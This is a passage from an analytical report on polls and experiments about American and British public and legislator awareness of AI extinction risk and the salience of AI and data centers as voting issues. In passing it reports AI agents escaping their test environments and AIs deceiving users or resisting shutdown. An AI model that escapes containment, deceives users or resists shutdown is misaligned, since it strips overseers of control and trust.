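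The Observatory's post also claims that awareness is growing faster, though it calls this more speculative. There are too few data points to confirm it. If the last survey took place about eight months after the one before, awareness grew by 1.25 points a month, compared with 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025. With samples of 300, chance could easily produce that difference even if the pace had been constant.

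These calculations assume that the 300 people are a random sample of Americans, but they came from Prolific, whose members find the site themselves. Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. People who do paid online tasks in their spare time probably read more about AI than other Americans do, and the Observatory mentions no weighting to correct for age, education or politics. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would not make the sample more representative.

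If Prolific's members have always been unusual in the same way, the level is too high but the trend is still informative. The trend is misleading only if the members have changed, which they may have. AI companies and researchers hire many people through such sites to rate chatbot output, and that work could make AI come to mind sooner. Some participants may also paste an open question into a chatbot, which might well include AI in its list of three.

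In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's post on the December 2025 survey, Otto acknowledged that the method was rough. Some participants did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. Otto did not find the 24% very meaningful by itself, but concluded that awareness was robustly rising and that majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. The post on the 2026 survey suggests that faster progress in AI and that summer's news of rogue agents raised the figure. Repeated surveys can't separate the effects of those two causes, but an experiment might.

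Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults almost the same question in the summer of 2024. They also used Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the British population by age, education, region, vote and other traits. About 9% named AI. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%).

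Respondents can name only three threats, so this method undercounts awareness. A person who knows the case for extinction risk from AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely causes counts as unaware. AI's share can also rise because people have become less worried about another threat, as may have happened with pandemics since 2022.

### How the question changes the answer

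British adults chose AI more often from a list. The polling company YouGov has asked them to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a set of options. *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% picked robots or AI in 2016. By 2023 the figure was about 17%, nearly twice what Elsey and Moss found a year later when respondents wrote in their own answers. To explain the difference, Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it in a list, while others may have thought of it but not said so for fear of looking silly.

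American figures show the opposite pattern. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 16% of Americans picked robots or AI from a list, while four months later 24% of the Observatory's sample named AI without a list. The format explains part of the gap, since people who may pick "up to three" items tend to pick about two. But most likely the Observatory's participants think about AI more than most Americans do, and the true unprompted figure for 2026 is below 34%, so the upward trend is more credible than the level.

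Direct questions produce much higher numbers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from earlier that month, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

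| Kind of question | What people had to do | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Say how much they have heard about AI | 48% "a lot", 96% at least a little (Pew Research Center, February 2026) |
| Self-rating | Say how much they know about AI | 45% a great deal or a good amount (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) |
| Quiz | Judge what AI can already do | 24% got at least 12 of 16 right (Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025) |
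| Unprompted | Name three possible causes of extinction | 34% named AI (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, summer 2026) |
| List | Pick up to three causes of extinction | 16% picked AI (YouGov, August 2025) |
| Direct | Say whether AI's threat to human survival concerns them | 73% very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, September 2026) |

Some of the differences in the table come from the dates, but the wording also matters a great deal. Two months after 16% picked AI from its list, YouGov asked Americans for Yahoo how likely various outcomes were, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that in the same poll of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced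 that humans could not control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents thought both were likely. The two views are not quite contradictory, but few people who had thought the matter through would hold both. Much of what people tell pollsters about AI and extinction is probably a reaction to the wording of the question.

Europeans also express concern when a pollster raises the subject. Politico's September 2026 poll covered 12,407 people in six countries. A Russian news report on the poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, puts the share worried about uncontrolled AI at 50.8% in Britain, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. Its American figure of 47.7% matches the 48% who, according to The Blaze, wanted to pause AI development, so the European figures probably measure support for a pause. They don't show how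 many Europeans had connected AI with extinction before they were asked.

Americans may know more by now than the Observatory's last survey indicates. In September 2026, after that survey, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the argument that followed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the poll asked whether people recognized the story, and people readily claim to have followed a story that a pollster has just described.

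The 73% and the 34% have different implications for ControlAI's strategy. If most people become concerned once someone mentions the danger, a campaign need not spend much effort on persuasion, which fits Alfour's view that persuasion is the easy step. But concern that appears only when a pollster asks is unlikely to influence a vote months later. The Observatory has found that some people who do not name AI still support a government-mandated pause, so support for regulation can come before awareness.

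None of these pollsters asked whether people had heard that leading AI scientists and company heads fear that AI could cause human extinction, the fact ControlAI most wants the public to know. Someone who wrote "robots" in the Observatory's survey may have read those warnings or may only have seen a film such as *The Terminator*.

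## Surveys of how much AI matters to voters

Many American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank it among their most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

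Voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two only slightly more often than other voters did. Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. The figure for everyone else was about one in 18, a difference that rounding alone could account for.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Their evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in each of most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. Two industries are weak evidence, but the idea is plausible.

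There are other possible explanations. A voter struggling with rent and angry about a war has already used two choices. Some voters may see no difference between the parties on AI, and so no reason to choose a candidate because of it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), an October survey by a progressive polling project, found that many people trusted neither party on AI or were unsure which to trust. Some of the 27% may also not hold the belief firmly, since answers about AI and extinction depend so much on the wording.

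Campaigners would need to respond differently in each case. If the belief is weak, repeating the message might help. If the parties look alike, a candidate who clearly takes a side could make AI matter more to voters without telling them anything new. If the danger feels remote, more information may do little until something goes wrong, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis.

### Salience during 2026

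The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Its closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of respondents named in April, August and September 2026 and fewer than 1% named in March, May, June and July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Respondents could name more than one problem, so naming another issue didn't prevent them from mentioning AI.

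The category may miss some concern about AI. Gallup might count someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot under unemployment, although unemployment also stood at only 1% in September. The environment was at 1% too, yet it has had its own federal agency for more than fifty years, so a low figure doesn't mean that a law is impossible or that it won't last. The figures can also change quickly. The share of Americans who named an economic problem rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

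Navigator has found a clearer rise. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December 2025, though AI was still far behind jobs and the cost of living. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) again described AI as a growing priority in October, though secondary to inflation and the economy.

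Opinions of AI itself were less steady. In September, 42% of Americans viewed it favourably and 51% unfavourably, but a month later 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. Support for more regulation rose from 60% in December to 66% in October, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported it.

Among surveys of people who had already voted, the November exit polls give the highest figures. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The combined 56% is for data centers, a narrower subject than AI. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News.

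CBS News and NBC News probably reported the same interviews, so their figures only weakly confirm each other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) puts the share calling data centers a major factor at "over half", which matches NBC's 56%. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that NBC worked with other news organisations.

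Voters in the NBC poll also chose the country's most important issue from a list of six. The economy got 39%, democracy 33%, immigration 14%, health 8%, foreign policy 4% and crime 3%. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how many voters would have put it first.

Two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit (2026), which cites the NBC exit poll. CBS News described the share only as "most voters". It updated its results as officials counted votes, so an early report with a different percentage may still be based on the same poll.

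The Annenberg Public Policy Center got a much lower figure in the summer, when 39% of adults expected AI to affect the country negatively. But Annenberg let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, and 35% did. Only 18% expected a positive effect, so about 68% of those who took a side expected a negative one. If the exit poll offered no middle answer, the two results agree closely.

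### Rating questions and forced choices

A rating question asks how important or urgent an issue is, while a forced-choice question makes people pick one or a few issues over others. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of 1,002 registered voters called federal AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Fox News finished that poll on 18 May. Eleven days later, The Argument began a forced-choice poll in which 6% put AI in their top two issues. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the days before the November election, in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data centers very important or the most important issue.

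| What people had to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% named computers or technology |
| Pick their two most important issues | The Argument, May and June | 6% picked AI |
| Name policy priorities | Navigator (Boudreau), September | 16% named AI |
| Rate the importance of limiting data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, October and November | 42% very important or most important |
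| Rate data centers as a factor in their vote | NBC exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin), November | 56% crucial or major |
| Rate the urgency of regulating AI | Fox News, May | 77% extremely or very urgent |

These figures can all be accurate. A voter might score the cost of living 10 out of 10, corruption 9 and AI 8. This voter would call AI very important if asked only about AI, but would leave it out if asked to name the two most important issues. If every voter were like this, 100% would rate AI very important and nobody would put it in their top two. Respondents can also rate AI highly without having to rate any other issue lower.

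Making voters choose among issues lowers the numbers for every issue, but it lowers AI's much more. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. When exit pollsters made voters choose one issue, 39% chose the economy. For the cost of living, the figure fell from about nine in ten to 48%, the share who picked it as their top issue in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. These leading issues lost about half their support, whereas AI fell from 77% to 6%, even though The Argument let people choose two issues. The polls differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that voters agree widely about AI and care more about other things.

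In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 38% of voters gave the same level of importance to keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, close to the 42% for limiting data centers.

A forced-choice question is probably the better guide for a politician deciding whether to defy the AI companies, because voters can choose only one candidate in each race. But it can miss an issue that would sway voters who are torn between candidates. Even 6% of voters could decide a close race if they actually voted based on AI and mostly favoured the same side.

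Ratings have the opposite problem, because people may name an issue that did not change their vote. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed having a data center nearby, yet Republicans overwhelmingly voted Republican. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) found some sign of an effect in August. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But frustration with the party in power could have led people both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic.

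### A change in the same people

The Annenberg panel is especially useful because most of its respondents were surveyed twice in 2026. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. 1,241 people took part both times.

| Share of adults | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
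| Strongly oppose them | 31% | 44% |
| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Democrats opposed | 57% | 69% |
| Independents opposed | 51% | 53% |
| Republicans opposed | 39% | 54% |
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |

Opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points in four months, and strong opposition accounted for all of the increase. Opposition rose most among Republicans, by 15 points, and a majority of them ended up opposed even though Trump supported building data centers. Each survey included only about 160 independents, so we can't conclude much from their smaller change.

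A change this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Annenberg's 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 17 points. Among people who answered both times, the average rise was 12.5 points, with a narrower interval of 9 to 16. Comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one is more precise, and it rules out the explanation that the second survey reached more opponents.

Meanwhile, people had not heard more about AI or become more pessimistic about its effect on the country. The share who thought government had done too little rose slightly, but that could be chance. So opposition to something connected with AI can grow quickly even when awareness of AI does not, which is a problem for the view that awareness is what's missing.

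Someone who holds that view could reply that Annenberg measured awareness of the wrong thing. According to the Associated Press report *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (PBS, 2026), few people had heard of a data center two years earlier. Learning that a company wanted to build one nearby may well have changed minds. This is a good reply, but it supports telling people about a specific project near their homes more than telling them about superintelligence.

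The panel also can't show how the news of AI agents escaping their test environments affected opinion, because about half of the summer interviews took place in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the escapes. Annenberg didn't ask whether data centers would influence people's votes, so the panel measures changes in people's opinions but not in how much the issue matters to them.

### What voters are worried about

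In the two surveys, Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years on 13 areas of life, which did not include superintelligence or extinction. People were most negative about privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Only 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 26% were unsure. Medical research was the one area where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Annenberg asked about some areas in early spring and others in summer, so small differences between areas mean little.

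People expect AI to hurt other workers more than themselves. In early spring, 29% of adults were very or somewhat worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Excluding the 30% who were not working, the figure was about 41%. But only 10% of all adults were very worried. This fits The Argument's explanation that people care less about a danger that has not reached their own lives.

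Data centers affect many people's lives, and most objections to them are local. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo, researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. About 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what campaigners for restraint want.

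Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* treats data centers as a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about inequality, technology companies and the future. The CBS News exit poll partly supports this, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also more opposed to local data centers. But Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist who works on energy policy, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers were not the most salient issue and mattered partly because people connected them with energy prices.

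The AI issue that became salient in 2026 was mainly data centers and their effects on the surrounding neighbourhood. Children, privacy and jobs are common worries, but the polls don't show that many people voted on them. There is no comparable measure for superintelligence, because Gallup's category is much broader and the exit pollsters asked about data centers. A politician could satisfy most voters concerned about data centers by keeping one out of the district, and the company could build it somewhere else.

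### What people in seven countries want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind of regulation people prefer when they have to weigh one goal against another. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read short, balanced descriptions of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They then saw pairs of hypothetical proposals, chose one from each pair, and rated both on a seven-point scale. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

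People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. If people split evenly in those pairs, they chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the aims differed (½ + 0.12/(2 × 0.57)).

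That is a clear majority, but much smaller than some direct questions produce. In a May Fox News poll, 80% of American voters said the priority should be protecting the public interest, and 19% said innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also had to weigh who would write the rules and where they would apply, which is closer to judging a real bill. Ratings again showed broad approval, with even the less popular kinds of proposal averaging above the midpoint.

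The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation in general more, but the study can't show that learning about AI was the cause. Well-educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than others.

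Lundgren and Tallberg argue that governments which put innovation first may face public resistance. That depends on salience, which they did not measure.

The results are less encouraging for an international ban on superintelligence, which would need both China and the United States because they are the two leading AI powers. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Fox News also found American voters almost evenly divided, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting the United States to act independently.

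## What politicians and their staff know about advanced AI

ControlAI's strategy assumes that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. There seems to be no published poll of legislators on whether they have. Pollsters have asked officials how well informed they feel, how often they use AI and who should regulate it. Many officials say they know little about AI, but nearly all the evidence that they haven't heard of extinction risk comes from campaigners.

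### Polls of people in office

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of random samples of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships. The first received 524 complete responses in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the second received 504 in May and June 2023, after its release. Across both years, 54% of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. By 2026, many local governments were deciding whether to restrict data centers.

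In a preprint of the same study, Hatz and colleagues reported that support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two years, but they found no significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have on subjects from surveillance and jobs to war between great powers. ChatGPT may have made regulation seem more urgent without making AI seem more dangerous. If so, officials can come to support rules without first becoming more worried, contrary to what campaigners usually assume. But each year's sample was separate, and Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

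They knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' views, Horowitz and Kahn's *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021). It surveyed 690 local officials in October 2020 about adopting AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

YouGov polled 108 British members of Parliament (MPs) in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023*. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 6% of the MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI and 69% thought they did not. About half of today's MPs first won their seats in 2024 or later, so these figures may no longer describe the House of Commons.

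A newer British poll, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), asked 102 MPs which of six arguments against using more AI would most persuade MPs. It did not test what they knew about AI. Fraud and abuse came first, with 31%. Another 29% chose the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict. Only 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs.

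The top two are about two MPs apart, so their order means little. The 29% suggests that many MPs think their colleagues would take a warning about uncontrolled AI seriously. But the argument did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and an MP could pick it from a list without having thought of it before. Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies make their case to politicians, thinks technical understanding "continues to lag in Westminster", where people know AI mostly through chatbots.

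American surveys from 2026 cover more people but provide less information about what those people know. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a large survey of federal officials by the research firm Penta Group, and its *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll of the state's legislature. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* gives results for congressional aides but not the number of respondents. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which bills they expected to pass. An earlier survey in that series, *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), had 85 respondents.

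| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penta Group (Axios) | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | Their own use of AI | About 60% use it daily; 27% say it informs their views, up from 17% in 2025 |
| Ohio legislature (Axios) | 40 of 132 members | Whether government should use AI more | 38% undecided |
| Capitol Pulse (HillFaith) | Congressional aides | Who should regulate AI | 57% want federal and state rules, 37% only federal ones |
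| The Canvass (Punchbowl News) | Senior congressional staff | Whether a federal AI framework will pass this Congress | 11% think it likely |

Politicians and aides who use AI every day may not know what its developers plan to build. When aides ask a chatbot about a bill to regulate AI, they are getting information from a product made by the industry the bill would regulate.

Percentages from a poll of a single legislature can also represent very few people. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation of AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. The published percentages are consistent with replies from 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case 11 Democrats and seven Republicans would have wanted it.

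Low response rates are a bigger problem. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey in December 2021 that covered their knowledge of AI. Only 129 offices, about 2%, took part. These offices resembled state legislatures as a whole, with slightly more Republicans, but they could still have been unusually interested in AI. People who answer surveys about AI probably are, so such surveys may overstate what legislators know.

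There seems to be no comparable poll of the European Parliament, although its members have already passed a comprehensive AI law.

### What campaigners found in meetings

Campaigners describe more basic gaps in knowledge. In ControlAI's impact report, Andrea Miotti writes that the group often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that many parliamentarians at the group's British briefings were surprised to learn that when an AI deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so.

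García Martínez also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who visited congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. At least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. The director of a member's district office asked for material to help explain what a data center is.

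All three writers have a stake in these stories because they use them to argue that campaigns like theirs need more money or people. None says how many of the lawmakers they met already knew the facts, and campaigners naturally remember the meetings that shocked them. The lawmakers they met may also have known less than most, since those who already understood the subject had less reason to accept an introductory briefing.

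Some gaps also matter more than others. Even a well-read AI researcher might not know the limits of whistleblower law, but someone who doesn't know what a data center is has probably barely followed the subject. That gap is also less likely now that data centers have become an election issue. By late 2026, most members of Congress had probably at least heard the word "superintelligence", since the president had used it at the United Nations and there was a bill to ban the technology.

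Still, the campaigners are probably right that many politicians had not come across the argument. Many American adults believe that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and more than a few legislators probably share that belief. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, congressional staff come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions. Hammond's think tank trains such staff, so he, like the campaigners, has an interest in saying that Congress knows little about AI.

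Politicians who learn about the danger may still not know how to respond to it. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in each meeting.

### Why it is hard for them to learn more

British MPs often have only two to five staff, who must keep up with constituents' problems as well as legislation on every subject. In Civic Future's *MP polling* (2025), 55% of 108 MPs said that new members did not get enough training and preparation. When YouGov asked which kinds of training new members would value most, from a list that did not include technology, 76% chose running an office and handling constituents' cases.

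The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice on technology. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, and a board with equal numbers from both parties approved them. Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that it was only "better than nothing".

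Companies fill much of the gap with their own briefings. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. The abolished office cost $45 million a year in today's money. The comparison is rough, since Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, but independent advice would be cheap by the industry's standards. Kosar thinks few politicians ask for it because voters assume Congress already has too many staff.

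Hiring experts is also difficult, because many of the people who understand AI best work for AI companies, at salaries Congress cannot match. Fellowships place technologists in congressional offices, though critics say that too many have links to the industry. Offices may also soon lose what they learn, because young staff tend to move on. The average age of the 12,000 or so congressional aides is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). A campaign may therefore have to brief the same office again two years later.

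Some company leaders have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so politicians who rely on the industry do not always come away reassured. The bigger problem is that legislators have few ways to check companies' claims about what a rule would cost or whether it would work. That encourages the same deference that Culpepper found in takeover policy.

Germany still has a parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release. This shows that a legislature can get independent advice quickly, but it doesn't show that members read the study or voted differently because of it.

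### What politicians think voters want

A politician can understand AI well and still be wrong about what voters think of it. In 2012 and 2014, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 US state legislative politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues, and compared the answers with actual opinion. Politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Republicans and Democrats disagreed even about voters in the same district.

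Their explanation is that politicians judge opinion partly from the people who contact them. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators in those years, particularly when the legislator was also a Republican. Later studies found that politicians made a similar error about climate policy, thinking ambitious action was much less popular than it was. The Daily Climate's *Politicians often underestimate public support for climate action, limiting policy ambition* attributes this partly to fossil-fuel companies' efforts to influence politicians.

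Nobody seems to have run the same test for AI, asking politicians to estimate their constituents' views and then polling the constituents. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* comes closest, comparing 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected technology to complement workers and favoured long-term policies, while citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. The study measured politicians' own beliefs, not their estimates of voters' beliefs. But a politician who assumes that constituents share their view of AI would underestimate how many want protection.

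García Martínez gives an example of politicians misjudging one another. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to some MPs and staff, they warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since supported it, though most have not signed. García Martínez does not say how many people gave the warning.

Politicians who hear about AI mainly from companies may underestimate voters' support for strict rules, while those who get many letters from campaigners may overestimate it, because a few committed people can send a lot of letters. By early 2026, some 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. Official consultations do little to correct either error. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025)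 describes research on consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, in which fewer than 1% of citizens took part and governments rarely showed how the comments had affected their decisions.

Correcting a politician's estimate of public support may not change much if the politician already knows, correctly, that few people will vote on AI.

### What a better survey would ask

A useful survey would ask about awareness, knowledge, salience and public opinion separately, and in an order that keeps the early questions from giving away the answers to later ones:

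1. Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? (An open question, before any mention of AI.)
2. Have you heard of any leading AI scientists or company heads warning of extinction, and if so, whom?
3. Does the law in your country require AI companies to test their most powerful systems before release? (Questions like this one need answers that the pollster can check.)
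4. Which three issues will take up most of your time this year?
5. What share of your constituents would support a ban on superintelligence, and what share would change their vote over it?
6. Who last briefed you or your staff about AI?

The pollster would put the fifth question to constituents at the same time, to see how far off the politicians were. Results for legislators and staff need to be separate, because an aide may know much that the member does not. Publishing the response rate would help readers judge how unusual the respondents were. So would including a few questions about AI in a longer survey on other subjects, which would attract fewer AI enthusiasts.

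Small samples also make changes in awareness hard to detect. If two random samples of 100 MPs showed awareness rising from 20% to 30%, chance could explain the difference, because the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points. With 300 MPs in each sample, the margin would be about 5 points. Few pollsters could get 300 MPs to answer, so interviewing the same 100 or so each time would be a more practical way to measure changes in their awareness.

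## Experiments that inform the public or politicians

Surveys can show that many politicians know little about advanced AI, but it takes an experiment to find out whether telling them more would change what they do. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people, here often legislators, to receive a message or not. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would usually produce, the message is probably the cause.

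Researchers have measured three kinds of outcome. The first is engagement, which means that a politician's office paid attention, for instance by clicking a link or coming to an event. The second is whether a politician took a side, either by voting or through a public endorsement such as cosponsoring a bill. The third is enacted policy, which means that a government did something different. An aide may click on a link about a bill that the member later votes against, and a member may vote for a bill that fails. Information has changed votes and policy in some experiments, but only on fairly minor policy measures. The experiment closest to ControlAI's strategy measured only engagement.

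### Emails about AI

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all 7,300 or so US state legislators. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), compared three kinds of email. One told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Another offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. Every email invited the office to a webinar that December.

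An office counted as engaged if it clicked through to the material or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical version did as well as the competitive one among both parties. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

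These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the base rate, the share of offices that engaged with the control email. If the base rate is b, a 28% increase means that 1,000 × b × 0.28 more offices engage per thousand emails. The base rates in this table are illustrative.

| Offices engaged by the control email | Gained per thousand emails with expert information | Gained per thousand emails with a story |
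|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 28 | 34 |

The upper rows are probably closer to the truth. Only about 2% of offices took part in the survey that Jacobson and colleagues emailed to state legislators that same month. A click takes less effort than a survey, but most offices ignore most unsolicited email. Even so, a few dozen extra offices would be a good result for a change of wording that takes almost no effort.

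Every office received some email, so the experiment compares ways of writing to legislators but doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had written. Clicks also don't show what the reader concluded. An office that engaged with the email about competition with China may have wanted to speed AI up. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about childcare on state legislators and found that stories can even reduce support for the policy they are meant to promote. A campaign that chose its emails by counting clicks would miss this effect.

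### Telling legislators what voters want

Politicians often misjudge public opinion, so correcting them might change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They studied New Mexico, where the governor had called a special session in the summer of 2008 to decide how to spend a budget surplus. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's proposals, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted, which could mean voting for or against a proposal.

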